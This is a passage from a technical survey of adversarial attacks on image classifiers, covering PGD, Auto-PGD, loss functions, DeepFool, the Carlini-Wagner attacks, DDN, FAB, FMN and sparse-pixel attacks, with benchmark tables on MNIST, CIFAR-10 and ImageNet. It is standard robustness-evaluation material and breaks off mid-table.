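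Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update with a random start, and their version became the standard. They called it projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss. The full procedure is:

1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
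3. Take a step of size α in the steepest direction, which is α · sign(g) for L∞.
4. Project the result onto the budget and the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong label.

The next table shows the results of this attack, with an ε of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The number of gradients is the number of forward and backward passes per image.

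| Attack | Steps | Runs | Gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The number of steps has to be chosen together with the step size, because their product limits how far a pixel can move. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.4, which is enough to get from its original value to the edge of the permitted range but not to cross the whole range, which is 0.6 wide. More steps strengthen the attack until the loss levels off. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8 levels, the accuracy of a network trained against PGD was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps of 2 levels each and 45.8% after 20.

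The random start moves the search away from the original image, where the gradient may be unhelpful, and makes the runs differ from one another, though perhaps not by much. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022), Tashiro and others argued that random starting points can give nearly identical outputs, so that every restart repeats the same search. They therefore spend the first few steps pushing the network's logits in a random direction before beginning the attack.

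To study the loss itself, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. It reached many different local maxima, far apart from each other but with very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima, and that robustness against PGD would therefore mean robustness against all such attacks. Their own results give reason for some caution. Accuracy was almost three points lower after twenty runs of 40 steps than after one, evidently because small differences in loss can decide whether the label changes.

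Mądry and colleagues also found perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image but still raised the loss, which no single gradient step would produce. One-step attacks are also a poor test of defences. Goodfellow and colleagues had cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness against PGD. These networks had learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces.

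### Which loss to maximise

The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is only a stand-in for that. Cross-entropy is the usual choice because it is also the usual training loss. In terms of the logits it is

CE = −Z_y + log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇Z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇Zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

If the model is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the coefficients in this formula are close to 0. This would not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign if arithmetic were exact, but it does in single precision, the usual number format. If the correct logit leads a single rival by 20, the rival's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1. The first term then disappears, which changes the direction of the gradient. If the lead exceeds about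 104, the computer also rounds the rival's probability to zero, and no gradient remains.

Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies rounding and underflow as the main sources of error in attacks that use cross-entropy. Yu proposes scaling the logits by a factor chosen to keep these errors small.

A defender can make a gradient attack fail without making the model any more robust. Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, so it cannot change the true robust accuracy, but it makes the model far more confident and can reduce the gradient to zero. A good attack should give the same result before and after this scaling.

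In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and others. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD had almost no effect. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack worked much better.

Cross-entropy's second weakness is that it depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the predicted label depends on whether another class has a higher probability. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255, in a ten-class problem the size of CIFAR-10. The table adds two other losses, calculated from the example's logits.

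| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Highest probability of a wrong class | 20.2% | 57.5% |
| Label | correct | wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Difference of logits | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | −0.358 | 0.135 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first version, which fails because the probability taken from the correct class is spread over many wrong classes and none of them overtakes the correct one.

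The difference of logits, often called the Carlini-Wagner or margin loss, compares the correct class directly with its strongest rival:

CW = max Zᵢ − Z_y, with the maximum taken over the wrong classes i

It is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. It does scale with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could still weaken the attack.

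Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(Z_y − max Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to all logits leaves both differences unchanged, and if all logits are multiplied by a positive constant, the constant cancels out. For a correctly classified image the ratio lies between −1 and 0. The denominator also steers the search towards images on which the top two classes are close together and the third is well behind.

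No loss is best on every model. Antoniou and colleagues ran 100 steps of plain PGD on 25 models trained for L∞ robustness. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.7% with cross-entropy and 60.4% with the difference of logits, while another had 46.3% and 47.4%. They then switched from cross-entropy to DLR halfway through the run, which adds no computation. The combined attack beat both single losses on all 25 models, lowering robust accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on ImageNet compared with the better of the two. Switching from the difference of logits to DLR barely improved the attack, presumably because the two losses are so similar.

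Loss values are also a doubtful way to compare models. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes two adversarially trained models whose average loss after 20 steps of PGD differed by only 0.052 at a budget of 0.1, while their robust accuracy differed by nearly 60 percentage points at a budget of 0.2. The different budgets make this contrast less surprising, but it is still a reason to report accuracy at each budget instead of inferring it from a loss curve.

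### Auto-PGD

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and the best value varies from model to model. Large steps explore the permitted region quickly but overshoot the maxima, while small steps refine a solution but explore slowly. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to start with large steps and shorten them when progress stalls, so the user chooses only the loss and the number of steps.

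**The update.** APGD first computes an ordinary PGD step, with step size η and steepest direction s(g):

z = P(xₖ + η · s(g))

It then mixes this with the previous movement, which is known as momentum:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

P stands for projection. The initial step size is 2ε, which under L∞ is enough to carry any pixel from one end of its range to the other. Momentum dampens these early jumps. (It also has a use in attacks that transfer between models, which a later section covers.)

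The algorithm checks whether to halve η at set points in the run, called checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss. It also does so if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss found has not improved since.

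Whenever APGD halves the step size, it restarts from the point with the highest loss found so far, so the finer search takes place around that point rather than wherever the last large step landed.

The checkpoints are set as fractions of the run, so a longer run spends more steps exploring. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher than in a shorter run. When PGD uses a fixed step size, its loss tends to level off early, regardless of how many steps remain.

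Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, on 37 with the difference of logits and on 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, for which a constant step of 2ε worked best. The table gives the average robust accuracy for APGD and for the PGD version that was most often the best of the six.

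| Attack | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing the step rule lowered average robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Much of the second drop comes from a few models on which attacks using cross-entropy fail almost completely. One of these models had a robust accuracy of 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.5% under APGD with DLR. On individual models, the difference-of-logits loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so DLR is the safer choice.

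The targeted version of APGD aims at one wrong class t at a time, with the loss

−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2)

The new denominator prevents the gradient from being zero when t is the third-highest class and the image still has its correct label. In that case, the original denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby.

Croce and Hein run this targeted version once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, and count any wrong label as a success. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, it beat the untargeted version with five restarts on 35 of 36 models, once by 12.5 points. Not all of the gain is due to the targets, because the targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted version had five. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually better.

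### The L1 version

The steepest L1 step changes so few values that an attack needs many steps to build up a good perturbation. Earlier L1 attacks changed a fixed share of the values at each step. SLIDE, the L1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, changes the 1% with the largest gradients by default, but the best share differs between models.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein's L1-APGD adjusts the share of values it changes at each step as it runs. It begins by changing the 20% of values with the largest gradients, all by the same amount. After every 4% of the run, it counts the values that differ between the original image and the best image so far. It then divides that count by 1.5 to set how many values each step changes, so the steps become sparser as the best perturbation does.

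The step size starts at ε. If the number of values per step has hardly fallen since the last adjustment, the algorithm divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the number has clearly fallen, the algorithm resets the step size to ε and returns to the best point.

They also found it useful to start with a budget larger than ε. Their stronger variant spends the first 30% of the run with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε, projecting the image onto the smaller ball at each change. The best perturbations tend to lie on the edges and corners of the L1 ball, which are hard to reach from within but are inside a larger ball.

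With 100 steps and an L1 budget of 12, L1-APGD beat all its competitors on eleven of twelve CIFAR-10 models. On a network trained for L∞ robustness, for example, it left a robust accuracy of 13.1%, compared with 19.7% for SLIDE. The exception was a model with masked gradients, where L1-APGD left 41.4% and an attack that uses no gradients left 20.2%.

### Stopping when the search repeats itself

Long PGD runs take a lot of computation. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note that the usual recommendation is at least 1,000 steps, and that an attack of this length on the ImageNet test set takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training. They found that much of this computation is repetition. For example, if one pixel is already at the limit of its range and the best change to another pixel is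 0, a step size of 0.01 can make the second pixel's change alternate between −0.005 and 0.005 for the rest of the run.

Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to a perturbation it has already tried, it will repeat the same steps and cannot succeed. Doldo and colleagues therefore store a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stop at the first repeat. They also stop as soon as the label changes, which the PGD implementations in three widely used attack libraries did not do. Together these rules removed up to 96% of the steps, depending on the model, without changing the measured robust accuracy. A repeated perturbation does not guarantee failure for attacks with momentum or models with random components, because the next step then depends on more than the current image.

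Doldo and colleagues also dispute that adaptive step sizes make attacks stronger, and report that PGD with a fixed step often matches or beats APGD. Antoniou and colleagues provide some support for this, as their plain PGD, with a fixed step of ε/4 and three losses in turn, beat untargeted APGD with either cross-entropy or DLR on all 15 CIFAR-10 models they tested. APGD's average advantage in Croce and Hein's own experiments was small enough that a longer run or a different set of models could plausibly erase it. The stronger argument for APGD is that it needs no tuning, whereas PGD with a badly chosen step size makes a defence look better than it is.

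## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

The minimum-norm problem is harder than the fixed-budget one. A fixed-budget attack can project an oversized perturbation back within the budget in a single step that takes little computation. A minimum-norm attack has no comparable step for returning an image to the misclassified side of the decision boundary, because nobody has a formula for where a deep network's boundary lies.

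### The penalty method

Szegedy and colleagues avoided the difficulty by minimising a weighted sum of size and loss. For a target label t they solved

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The constant c determines how heavily the formula penalizes large perturbations. If c is too high, the solution barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The method therefore searches for the largest c that still changes the label. The paper describes this as the minimum c that works, but in its formula a larger c gives a smaller perturbation. The method would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, but for a deep network it gives an approximation.

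Their solver, L-BFGS, estimates a function's curvature from its most recent gradients and uses the estimate to choose better steps than plain gradient descent. They used a version that also keeps each variable between fixed limits, so pixel values stay in the valid range.

The table shows how far MNIST training digits had to be altered, on average, to reduce each classifier's accuracy to zero. The last column converts the root-mean-square distortion to an L2 size.

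| Classifier | Test error on clean digits | Distortion | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Linear, on features from an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The classifier that needed the largest changes was also by far the least accurate. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels out of 255. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that were not used to make them, which a later section covers.

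### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation has an exact formula. Let the score be g(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at g(x) = 0. To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to change the score by |g(x)|. Per unit of size, the steepest steps in the previous section change the score by ‖w‖₂ under L2, ‖w‖₁ under L∞, and the largest single |wᵢ| under L1. The distance to the boundary is |g(x)| divided by the value for the chosen norm. The table gives these distances for weights w = (3, −4, 0, 12) and a score of 1.3, ignoring the pixel range.

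| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Distance in the example | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | \|g(x)\| / ‖w‖₂ | 1.3 / 13 = 0.100 | (−0.023, 0.031, 0, −0.092) |
| L∞ | \|g(x)\| / ‖w‖₁ | 1.3 / 19 = 0.068 | (−0.068, 0.068, 0, −0.068) |
| L1 | \|g(x)\| / ‖w‖∞ | 1.3 / 12 = 0.108 | (0, 0, 0, −0.108) |

The general rule for an Lp norm is to divide by the Lq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

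With more than two classes, there is one boundary between the correct class y and each rival k, where their logits are equal. The distance to it is

(Z_y − Z_k) / ‖∇Z_k − ∇Z_y‖_q

The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the nearest boundary. If a class's logit is 2 below the highest and the norm in the denominator is 10, its boundary is 0.2 away. A class whose logit is 3 below the highest has a boundary only 0.1 away if the norm is 30.

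### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula to deep networks by pretending, at each step, that the network is linear around the current image:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Use the formula to estimate the distance to the boundary with every other class.
3. Move the image onto the nearest of these estimated boundaries by the shortest route.
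4. Repeat from the new image until the label changes.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the search often ends exactly on the boundary.

With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It usually needed fewer than three steps. But it is greedy, so the boundary point it reaches may not be the closest one to the original image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared networks by averaging the relative distortion, ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, over the test set. The table gives this average for three networks under three attacks, with the time per image in brackets.

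| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | not run | 0.047 (0.08 s) |

DeepFool found perturbations as small as those of the L-BFGS attack, or smaller, in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with FGSM is less fair because FGSM works under L∞, which spreads its changes evenly, and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave every image the same ε. That ε was large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so most received a larger perturbation than they needed. When the researchers measured both attacks in L∞, the gap in perturbation size shrank to a factor of between two and three.

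Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that measuring robustness with a crude attack can give misleading results. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the benefit of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### The Carlini and Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method and tested its ingredients one by one. Their L2 attack solves

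minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where t is the target label and

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ), with the inner maximum taken over all classes i other than t

While the target class trails, f is positive, and minimizing it raises the target's logit. Once the target leads by the confidence margin κ, f stops falling and only the size term is left to reduce. With κ = 0, the setting used for the main results, the search settles just across the boundary. A larger κ gives an image that the model misclassifies with more confidence, which makes the image more likely to fool other models.

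Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 attacks. Cross-entropy produced perturbations about 25% larger on average, and three functions built from probabilities instead of logits failed on roughly half of the attacks. They attribute these failures to the fact that small perturbations barely change a probability near a confidently classified image but change it sharply near the boundary. In one measurement, the gradient grew from about 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ between the two. A constant c large enough to get the search started is therefore far too large later, when it outweighs the size term.

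**Keeping the pixels valid.** The attack does not adjust δ directly. It adjusts a new variable w for each pixel value, with

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the result lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so any optimiser can be used. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. They worried that clipping after every step would disrupt optimisers with momentum, and that clipping inside the function would create flat regions where a search gets stuck. In their experiment, clipping after every step did marginally better than tanh with the chosen f, so the choice of loss evidently matters much more than the use of tanh.

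In this version c multiplies the loss, so a small c favours a small perturbation. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target label. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. The smallest working c came within 5% of the best result for 70% of images and within 30% for 98%.

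The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change δᵢ by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed. It then resets the lowest-contributing pixel to its original value, bars it from changing again, and reruns the L2 attack on the rest. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack returns the last successful set of pixels. Ranking pixels only by the size of their change is simpler, but it resulted in 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

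**The L∞ version.** A penalty on the largest change acts on one pixel at a time. Gradient descent reduces that pixel, another becomes the largest, and the search swings between the two. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, the attack lowers it by 10% and continues from the current solution, until it can make no further progress.

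The L0, L2 and L∞ attacks all reached the target label on every image. The L0 and L2 attacks improved most on earlier work. The L∞ attack was about level with iterative FGSM, which found smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could pick the easiest target. The L∞ attack could give an ImageNet photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones.

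### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at a defence called defensive distillation. The defender first trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature. The defender then uses that network's probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, again with the logits divided by T, and removes the division when the second network goes into use. Defensive distillation's inventors reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

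Dividing the logits by a temperature T during training teaches the network to produce logits about T times larger. At a temperature of 100, their average total magnitude rose from 5.8 to 482. Without the division, logits this large mask the gradients, just as multiplying an ordinary network's logits by 100 can.

Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), by scaling the logits back down and making two other small changes to an existing attack. The modified attack reached the chosen label on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their new attacks did not need these changes because they use logits. The table shows the average perturbation size for a randomly chosen target label. The success rate was 100% in every cell.

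| Attack | MNIST | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distilled | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 | 410 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.006 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ sizes of the perturbations rose by around 80%. But an L2 change of 0.60 is still tiny, and a defence that was supposed to stop 99.5% of attacks stopped none of theirs. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Higher temperatures only made the older attacks fail more often.

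### Adjusting the budget instead of the penalty

Most of the L2 attack's computation goes into the search for c, because each new value requires another full optimisation. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best value on MNIST varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵.

Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no penalty. It takes ordinary gradient steps to find a direction and controls the length of the perturbation separately, through a budget ε that starts at 1:

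1. If the current image already has a wrong label, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
2. Take a step in the direction of the cross-entropy gradient, rescaled so that its length does not depend on the gradient's.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε exactly.
4. Clip the image to the valid range and round it to 256 levels.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. Near the boundary it alternates between success and failure, and the search is fine because each pair of steps multiplies ε by only 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. The 5% follows from the image format, since a hundred successive reductions bring ε from 1 down to about 0.006, or 1.5 levels out of 255. Rounding a perturbation of that length leaves a change of one level in one value, the smallest possible.

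The table gives median L2 perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets. A failed attack counts as a very large perturbation when the median is computed.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.41 (54,007) | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.398 (21,309) |
| DeepFool | 2.29 (98) | 0.150 (25) | 0.266 (41) |
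| DDN, 100 steps | 1.45 (100) | 0.133 (100) | 0.323 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.43 (1,000) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.319 (1,000) |

DDN came within 3% of the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. It took ten minutes to attack the 1,000 ImageNet images, while Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours. DDN is fast enough for adversarial training, and Rony and colleagues used it to train robust models.

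DeepFool's figures are harder to interpret. It has the smallest median of all the attacks on ImageNet, but in Carlini and Wagner's test on the same type of network, its average was 0.91 and their own attack's was 0.32. The ranking may depend on the implementations, because Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues took one from a library and converted the Carlini-Wagner attack to different software. Rounding, which Rony and colleagues mention only for DDN, may also matter. An L2 size of 0.266 on these images averages about an eighth of a level per value, and rounding could largely erase a change that small.

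The ranking of these attacks is clearer on adversarially trained models. With an L2 budget of 1.5, an MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 69.9% under DDN.

### Following the boundary

DeepFool stops as soon as the image is misclassified, without then reducing the distance to the original image. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keeps DeepFool's linear estimate of the boundary but also steers the search towards the original. It works for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

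At each step, FAB finds the nearest estimated boundary and computes two shortest moves onto it, d from the current image x and d₀ from the original x₀. These are exact projections that respect the pixel range, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and clips afterwards. The next image is a weighted average of the two results, with a slight overshoot η to get across the boundary:

x_next = (1 − α)(x + ηd) + α(x₀ + ηd₀)

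The weight on the original is

α = ‖d‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d₀‖), up to a maximum of 0.1

The linear estimate is computed at the current image, so it is most reliable near that image. When the current image is close to the decision boundary, α is small and the attack stays near that image.

If the classifier mislabels the new image, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original, x₀, and repeats the process from there, so it follows the boundary while getting closer to x₀. Finally, it tries three times to find an even closer misclassified point on the line between its best result and x₀.

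FAB needs no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result, because the constant cancels out of the distance formula. These properties helped against a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and others. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, PGD with cross-entropy left an apparent robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million reduced that to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% with its default settings.

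Croce and Hein compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using five perturbation budgets for each norm. The table gives each attack's average robust accuracy over the 30 combinations of model and budget, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 58.8% | 56.1% | – |
| SparseFool | – | – | 64.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 45.1% | – |
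| Elastic-net | – | – | 35.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 46.1% | 44.9% | 49.5% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 45.5% | 35.6% | 29.5% |

FAB's lead over PGD is small in L∞ and large in L1 and L2, partly because PGD fails badly in those two norms on an MNIST model with masked gradients. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in L∞ and L2.

Like DeepFool, FAB needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand classes. Croce and Hein therefore added a version that considers only the boundary with one chosen class at a time. This version became part of AutoAttack, the standard suite that a later section covers.

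### One attack for four norms

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which extends DDN's idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

FMN sets its own starting budget, ε. Until it first finds an adversarial example, it uses the distance formula to estimate the distance to the boundary and sets ε to the perturbation's current size plus that distance. After that, it raises or lowers ε by a percentage that shrinks over the run, which reduces oscillation around the boundary.

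It also projects the perturbation onto the budget, so one already within the limit stays unchanged. For L0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, and Pintor and colleagues argue that this hinders the search in other norms, especially sparse ones.

Finally, FMN uses the difference of logits where DDN uses cross-entropy.

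Pintor and colleagues compared these attacks with the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image of another class and follows the boundary towards the original. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, FMN's median L1 size was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for Brendel-Bethge and 4.79 for FAB. FMN needed 48 queries (forward passes) to come within 10% of its final value, while Brendel-Bethge needed 674 and FAB needed 124. In L2 and L∞, the sizes were nearly the same for all the recent attacks. DDN converged faster than FMN in L2, taking 13 queries compared with FMN's 28.

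These are best-case figures for every attack in the comparison, because Pintor and colleagues ran each one many times per image with different settings and kept the best result. With one group of settings for the whole dataset, FMN's median L1 size rose to 4.28 and FAB's to 7.02. FMN was therefore less sensitive to its settings than the other attacks, but they still matter enough that *HO-FMN* (2024) automates choosing them.

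### Attacks that change few pixels

The L0 versions of these attacks adapt methods designed for other norms. Other attacks were designed for sparse changes from the start. All of these methods approximate the minimum, because finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general when the attacker has to choose both which pixels to change and how to change them.

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, changes pixels two at a time. For every pair, it uses the gradients of the logits to compute A, the rate at which raising both pixels raises the target class's logit, and B, the rate at which it raises the sum of the other logits. It picks the pair with the largest −A·B among those with positive A and negative B, and sets both pixels to an extreme value. It repeats this until the label changes or it has altered too many pixels. According to *Adversarial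 Examples: Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning* (2017), the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input on average, which would be about 32 pixels of an MNIST digit.

Carlini and Wagner identified two weaknesses in JSMA. It treats all rival classes as equally important, so it will reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15. It also examines every pair of pixels at each step, which takes about 2³⁶ operations on ImageNet, and they could not run it on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, JSMA changed 58 pixels on average for a random target, while their own L0 attack changed 13.

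**EAD.** The elastic-net attack, by Chen and colleagues, adds an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner problem:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The L1 term pushes small changes to exactly zero, and β sets how strongly. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, EAD has to search for c. EAD was the strongest L1 attack after FAB in Croce and Hein's comparison. However, a small L1 size does not guarantee few changed pixels, and EAD does poorly in L0.

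**SparseFool**, by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, replaces the boundary with a linear approximation, as DeepFool does, and then moves towards it under L1. The shortest L1 route changes only the value with the largest weight (see the table of distances). Once that value reaches the end of its range, the attack changes the value with the next largest weight. SparseFool is fast, but its average robust accuracy of 64.5% is by far the worst result of the L1 attacks in the table above.

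The one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues changes only one pixel, but can give it any colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion combinations, too many to try them all. The attack instead uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate pixels and recombines the more successful ones. It is a black-box attack because it needs only the model's output probabilities. It can show that changing one pixel is enough to fool the classifier on a given image, but if it fails, it doesn't show how many pixels would be needed.

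**σ-zero.** Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed values with a smooth function that gradient descent can handle:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. For the perturbation (0.2, −0.4, 0, 0.4), the terms are 0.976, 0.994, 0 and 0.994, which add up to 2.96, close to the true count of 3 changed values. A change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09, so the term falls gradually to zero and the search can follow its gradient. A smaller σ would bring the sum closer to the true count but make each term change more abruptly near zero.

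The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of values in the image, plus the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. That lead is counted as zero once the image is misclassified. The search therefore focuses on changing the label while it is correct and on removing changes once it is wrong, with no constant c to tune.

When Cinà and colleagues used the smooth count alone, the attack slightly changed every value in the image. σ-zero therefore sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the attack is succeeding and falls while it is failing.

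The table compares sparse attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and an ordinary ImageNet network. It gives the median number of changed values, with the seconds per image in brackets. An image that the model already misclassifies counts as zero changes, and a pixel's three colour values count separately.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 3,072 (11.3) | not run |
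| EAD | 90 (1.9) | 460 (4.1) |
| FMN | 26 (0.6) | 12 (0.7) |
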